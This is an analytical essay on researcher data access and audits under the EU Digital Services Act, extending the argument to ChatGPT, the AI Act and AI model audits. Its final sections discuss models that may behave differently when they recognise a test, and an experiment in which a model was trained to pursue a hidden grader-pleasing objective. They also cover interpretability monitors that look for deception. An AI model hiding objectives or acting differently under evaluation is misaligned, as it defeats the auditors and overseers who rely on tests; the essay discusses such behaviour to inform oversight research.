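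The DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) gives a first-hand account of a failed application for TikTok data, submitted on the day the portal opened. Two members of the team had taken part in a pilot project on this procedure. The Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026 because it failed five of seven criteria. Among other things, the team had not shown clearly enough that it was independent of commercial interests and could keep the data secure.

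If people who had rehearsed the process could not meet its requirements, researchers with less support are unlikely to do better. Coordinators are supposed to refuse inadequate applications, though, and the first decisions under a new law are bound to be slow. Weller also noted that a study of several platforms needs a separate application for each one.

Applicants must also specify data they have never seen, a difficulty that Botero Arcila and colleagues identified. In a study of polarisation, for example, a sample of posts containing chosen keywords may be of little use, because whether a user's views are extreme depends on where everyone else stands. European politics makes this harder, because a left-right scale developed for American users misses divisions over matters such as the EU or distrust of elites. A researcher may need data on a whole network before knowing which divisions to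 measure.

Article 6 of the final delegated act requires each platform to publish a data catalogue, contrary to Botero Arcila and colleagues, who write that the act dropped a duty to give researchers an overview of the data that platforms hold. The catalogues need not be complete, and Bruns reports that Weller has found them superficial so far. Applicants may ask for data that a catalogue leaves out, but they first have to guess that it exists.

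Neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms use this gap to narrow the term to aggregated, anonymised and quantified datasets that the platforms have defined in advance. Such datasets suit quantitative studies but are much less useful to humanities researchers who want to interpret how people in a particular community talk to each other.

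### Standard tools or tailored access?

Leerssen hoped that tailored requests would gradually turn into standard tools. The delegated act partly supports this by requiring coordinators to publish an overview of every request they send to a platform, including the type of data and the conditions of access. But this register depends on successful applications, and by September 2026 there were none that others could copy.

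The standard tools have come first instead. They have serious defects, but the Commission can order a platform to fix a defect for everyone at once. Its decision on X's terms of service stands to help every eligible researcher, while a coordinator who approves an application helps only one team. The Ad Library study also suggests that a simple public tool attracts people who would never apply for vetted access, such as a local reporter with a tip. For the next few years, regulators would probably gain more by improving the public archives and research APIs and protecting scraping than by waiting for individual requests to accumulate.

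Standard tools cannot fully replace tailored access. No platform could safely open an API to records of what each person watched, and outsiders cannot scrape posts that are no longer online. Coordinators should focus their limited time on requests for these kinds of data.

### Evidence that platforms do not hold

Even perfect access to platform data would leave out part of what the DSA is meant to address. Stravato Emes (2026), in *Why Better Platform Data Won’t Show Regulators What They Need to See*, gives the example of a log showing that a user received a series of videos about body image at 11 pm. The log does not show whether the user had gone looking for them or had slid into something harmful. Platforms must assess risks to mental health, but their records mostly cover what they delivered and how people reacted on the screen, and contain little about how they felt afterwards.

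Stravato Emes proposes collecting this evidence by repeatedly asking users short questions during their daily lives and combining their answers with platform data. Psychologists and public health researchers already use this method. It would not establish cause by itself, since a person who is already unhappy may seek out distressing videos, and volunteers may differ from other users.

In 2020, researchers at New York University asked YouTube users to move through the site according to randomly assigned rules and recorded what it recommended to them. Botero Arcila and colleagues explain that this let the researchers separate the recommender's effect from that of the users' own choices, which is not possible with viewing histories alone. The DSA does not help researchers recruit or pay volunteers for such experiments. Rieder and Hofmann counted money and lasting institutions among the conditions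 for observing platforms, and for this kind of evidence they matter more than a right of access.

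## Does the argument hold for audits and AI models?

*Outside the Black Box* is about social media, but other scholars have extended observability to AI models. In the same year as that paper, Leerssen (2024) wrote a post on generative AI, *Embedded GenAI on Social Media*, about tools that let Facebook and Instagram users generate pictures inside the app. The post covers liability, risk management and the labelling of AI content, but does not mention observability. The DSA already requires very large platforms to undergo audits, so observability does not need to be extended to cover them.

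### What the yearly audit checks

Article 37 of the DSA, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires every very large platform to undergo an independent audit at least once a year, at its own expense. The auditors check whether the platform has met its duties under Chapter III, which covers moderation, advertising, systemic risks and data access, and whether it has kept any commitments made under EU codes of conduct and crisis protocols. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) points out in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* that the platforms select the auditors themselves.

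Rieder and Hofmann's objection to snapshots also applies to yearly audits. If a platform changed its ranking in March and changed it back in May, the public might first read about it in an audit report in late November. The objection applies less to what the auditors themselves can find, since they examine a whole period and can ask for records of it, although what they find still depends on what they look for.

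In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024), Terzis, Veale and Gaumann reviewed the audit rules in the DSA and Britain's Online Safety Act. They expected traditional auditing firms to use their own standardised methods, and warned that subcontracting and tight deadlines could crowd out more ambitious ways of testing algorithms.

The first round of audits largely confirmed them. Albert (2025) found in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. On systemic risks, the auditors mostly checked paperwork, such as whether a platform had documented its risk assessment and linked each risk to a countermeasure. Platforms must also assess the risks of any new feature likely to have a critical impact before launching it. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer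 internal policies on when to do this, but did not say whether any particular feature should have been assessed.

Auditors were stricter about other duties than about assessing and reducing systemic risks. According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, all but one of the 19 audit reports for 2024 contained negative conclusions, but only X received any on systemic risks. Four other services (AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok) received no opinion on some of their systemic risk duties, because an industry group had advised auditors to withhold one in many cases where the Commission was already investigating. The auditors' stated reason was that the Commission might have evidence they had not seen.

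X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, ignored that advice. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender systems, moderation and advertising affected systemic risks. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations and hired another firm, BDO, for the next round. BDO followed the industry group's advice and gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. Albert notes that the DSA doesn't require a platform to keep the same auditor, and that other EU audit rules even require rotation, but a platform has little reason to worry about an audit if it can replace an auditor that criticizes it.

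### The 2026 reports

An auditor can criticize a company and still keep it as a client. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes how, in the reports published in late 2026, FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year running. Pornhub had again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. FTI rejected that reasoning, and so judged the substance of the decision, which few auditors had done in the first round. But Pornhub was still refusing a year after its first negative rating, which shows how little an audit can force a company to do.

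In their risk assessments, the companies now treat generative AI as part of many other risks. TikTok reported that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to 31 March 2026, about 70 per cent of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir could not tell whether the labels covered all the synthetic content on TikTok. The Commission is investigating X over sexual images made with Grok. X acknowledged that AI makes such images cheaper to produce, but mostly described them as content made elsewhere.

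Data collected by outside researchers would help check both claims. They could use a random sample of TikTok videos to estimate how many AI-generated ones carry no label, and they could collect Grok's public replies on X and count the sexual images among them. They wouldn't need an explanation of how the models work to do either.

Scott and Jahangir's outlet, Tech Policy Press, has also put the risk and audit reports into one public library, searchable with an AI assistant. Readers can now compare what a company wrote in successive years, or what several companies wrote about the same risk. The yearly snapshots now form a series, but they are still documents about the companies' conduct.

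### What auditors can see that researchers cannot

Auditors have a right to information that researchers cannot scrape. The DSA gives them access to a platform's premises and all relevant data, and requires the platform to answer their questions. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), their tests can include algorithmic systems.

When FTI audited X, the company said it had assessed data-related risks separately but could not produce the assessment. FTI also could not verify that X had kept the legally required records of its risk assessments. An outside observer would have learned neither fact, even with access to every post ever published on X. Observers can establish what happened on a platform, but they usually need internal records to establish what the company knew and did about it.

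Auditors could also check the data that outsiders receive. Zornetta writes in *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026) that doubts about the reliability of platforms' data have led to sustained calls for ways to verify it. For example, when X's disclosures about automated moderation contradicted one another, an auditor could have traced a sample of the decisions through X's internal logs.

So the case against audits is weaker than the case against letting platforms buy them from auditors on the market. More frequent audits would not make auditors less dependent on their clients. It would help more if the Commission appointed the auditors and charged the platforms for the work, and if auditors published their methods in enough detail for others to criticise them.

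### Three conditions for AI

Ferrari, van Dijck and van den Bosch carried observability over to generative AI in *Observe, Inspect, Modify* (2023). They set out three conditions for public oversight, which Papaevangelou and Votta summarise:

- Industrial observability is the capacity to examine the connected material and economic layers on which generative AI depends. This would include who supplies the chips, cloud computing and training data, and which companies rely on which others.
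- Public inspectability means that regulators can inspect each of those layers in depth.
- Technical modifiability is the capacity to make fundamental changes to a system so that it complies with oversight.

Only industrial observability resembles what Leerssen proposes, and it covers more than the behaviour of a single service. Public inspectability means looking inside the system, while modifiability is the power to act on what people have learned. Papaevangelou and Votta take modifiability as a sign that observability itself must expand when applied to technology companies. They would add live information about how many human moderators a platform employs and how much computing power it uses. The scholars who first adapted the idea to AI thus did not expect outside data to be enough.

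### What ChatGPT's designation opens up

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, making it the first generative AI service subject to the DSA's strictest rules. Its developer, OpenAI, has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* reports that the Commission reasoned that ChatGPT answers prompts partly by searching the web, and called it a "hybrid service". OpenAI declared 159.1 million EU users of its search function, more than three times the threshold for designation.

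The designation brings OpenAI under both of the DSA's data-access routes for researchers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect Article 40(12) to give researchers a right to whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. On a social network, this means posts and view counts. A chatbot has few equivalents because each conversation is private. Article 40(12) may mostly protect researchers who send ChatGPT many questions and record the replies.

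Suppose a researcher sends ChatGPT the same 500 questions about current events every week and notes which news sites it cites. If local newspapers fell from 10 to 4 per cent of the citations, that would be good evidence of a change relevant to media pluralism. But real users may ask different questions, and the researcher cannot know how many of them click through to a cited site. OpenAI has that information, so a study of ChatGPT's effect on publishers would need non-public data under Article 40(4).

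That route has been slow. Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote on 4 September that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study whether Google's AI summaries divert readers from news sites. But coordinators had approved no applications by mid-September, so AlgorithmWatch had probably applied but not yet received any data.

OpenAI must also publish an advertising archive. On 24 August, it began showing advertisements related to the topic of the conversation in ChatGPT across 31 markets. Advertisers supply "context hints" describing the conversations where their products may be relevant. Olaizola Rosenblat wants the archive to include these hints. This would show, for example, whether a company can ask to appear beside a user's description of health symptoms. But the DSA requires the archive to disclose the main targeting parameters only for advertisements aimed at particular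 groups of users, and OpenAI might argue that a topic is not a group. Facebook's Ad Library had a similar gap because it left out targeting criteria.

The scope of the designation is also uncertain. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, relays a Politico report that the designation leaves most conversations uncovered. A request to name the candidates in a local election should fall under the DSA, while a discussion of whom to vote for may not. Vermeulen and Lemoine read the law more broadly. OpenAI must assess risks from its service and "related systems", and they think there is a case for treating the chat function as a related system. On 2 September, the media lawyer Mast (2026) commented in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf* that legislators had designed the DSA for services that distribute other people's content. The Commission had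 not yet published its decision. If the narrow reading prevails, researchers will have a right to study little of ChatGPT beyond the part that most resembles Google.

### Why the AI Act does not fill the gap

The EU's AI Act gives outside researchers no right to data comparable to the one in Article 40 of the Digital Services Act. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of the content they used for training, but they must provide technical documentation only to the authorities and to companies that build on the model. The Commission can demand access to a model and evaluate it itself or through independent experts. A university researcher whose question differs from the Commission's has no procedure for requesting data. In Leerssen's terms, the Act mostly provides explanations and inspections for regulators.

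Mast suggests that the two laws could complement each other, with the AI Act covering risks of the model and the DSA covering the service as people use it. They also overlap. Leerssen points to recital 118 of the AI Act, which concerns models embedded in very large platforms and search engines. If the company manages its risks under the DSA, authorities should presume that it has met the corresponding duties of the AI Act, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. Leerssen warns that very similar AI tools could end up under different rules. Access to data differs in the same way, since researchers can request data about an image generator built into Instagram but have no such right for an equally capable one with its own website and too few users for designation under the DSA.

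### Usage data and model internals

Much of Leerssen's reasoning carries over to AI models. The harm a chatbot does depends on who uses it and for what, and its developer holds nearly all the records of that use. Researchers also still can't fully explain how a model works. In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of neural networks, announced a change of priorities. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and that the team would concentrate on safety work that could produce results within 18 months.

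Usage data is also better than testing at revealing rare failures. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation out of 100,000. A tester who holds 10,000 conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing this at least once, since *1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.095*. If the public holds 50 million conversations a day, it happens about 500 times a day, and the developer's logs contain every case. Someone still has to find those cases, probably with a classifier that makes mistakes. People also tell chatbots things they would never post, so outsiders would need to study the logs in the kind of secure environment that coordinators can require for sensitive platform data.

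Logs have another advantage if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, because they record how it treats real users. But they contain only what has already happened. A model may have a dangerous ability that nobody has yet tried to use, or may misbehave only in a situation that has not yet arisen. Before release, there are no public users to observe. A social media regulator can often wait for evidence of harm and then order a change, but even one case may be unacceptable for some of the dangers that people fear from AI, such as help with a biological weapon.

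This is the main reason auditors of AI models want to look inside them. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors with black-box access, who can only send queries and read the answers, will miss important problems. With access to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, auditors can search more efficiently for inputs that make it fail, or retrain it to see whether it has abilities it doesn't normally show. The paper also calls for auditors to have information about training data, internal test results and deployment. A black-box auditor sees much less than Leerssen's observer, who learns what a system has shown to everybody.

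A later experiment at Anthropic, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025), supported them. The researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, giving answers it believed automated graders would rate highly, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model failed. Since that team lacked both kinds of access, the result does not show how much each contributed. The experiment also tested only one model, with a planted flaw.

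According to Lindsey's update, Anthropic can increasingly translate a model's internal activity into text, and such tools are becoming the basis of monitors it runs on deployed models. Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, but an auditor can notice an internal sign of deception and investigate further without understanding the whole network. Leerssen's criticism of explanations is therefore less convincing for AI models than for feeds, where researchers who know what users saw already have much of what they need.

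### Evaluators inside the companies

Two AI developers have given outsiders standing access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to employees'. The company compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

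Leerssen's paper predates these agreements, so comparing them with Article 40 is an extension of Leerssen's argument, not part of it. The evaluators can examine a company in more depth than any vetted researcher is likely to, because they can follow its work from within, while vetted researchers see only the data they thought to request.

A legal right gives researchers much more independence than these deals do. Under Article 40(4), a public authority selects the researchers, whereas here the companies decided whom to admit and on what terms, and no law obliges them to continue. Rieder and Hofmann would class these deals as access agreements, like Facebook's with Social Science One. Twitter showed how quickly a company can end voluntary access when it withdrew its academic programme.

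The comparison with bank examiners fails for the same reason, since a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners. The experts the Commission can appoint under the AI Act are more like bank examiners. But because they work for the regulator, other researchers would still need a right to data to investigate questions the Commission has not asked.
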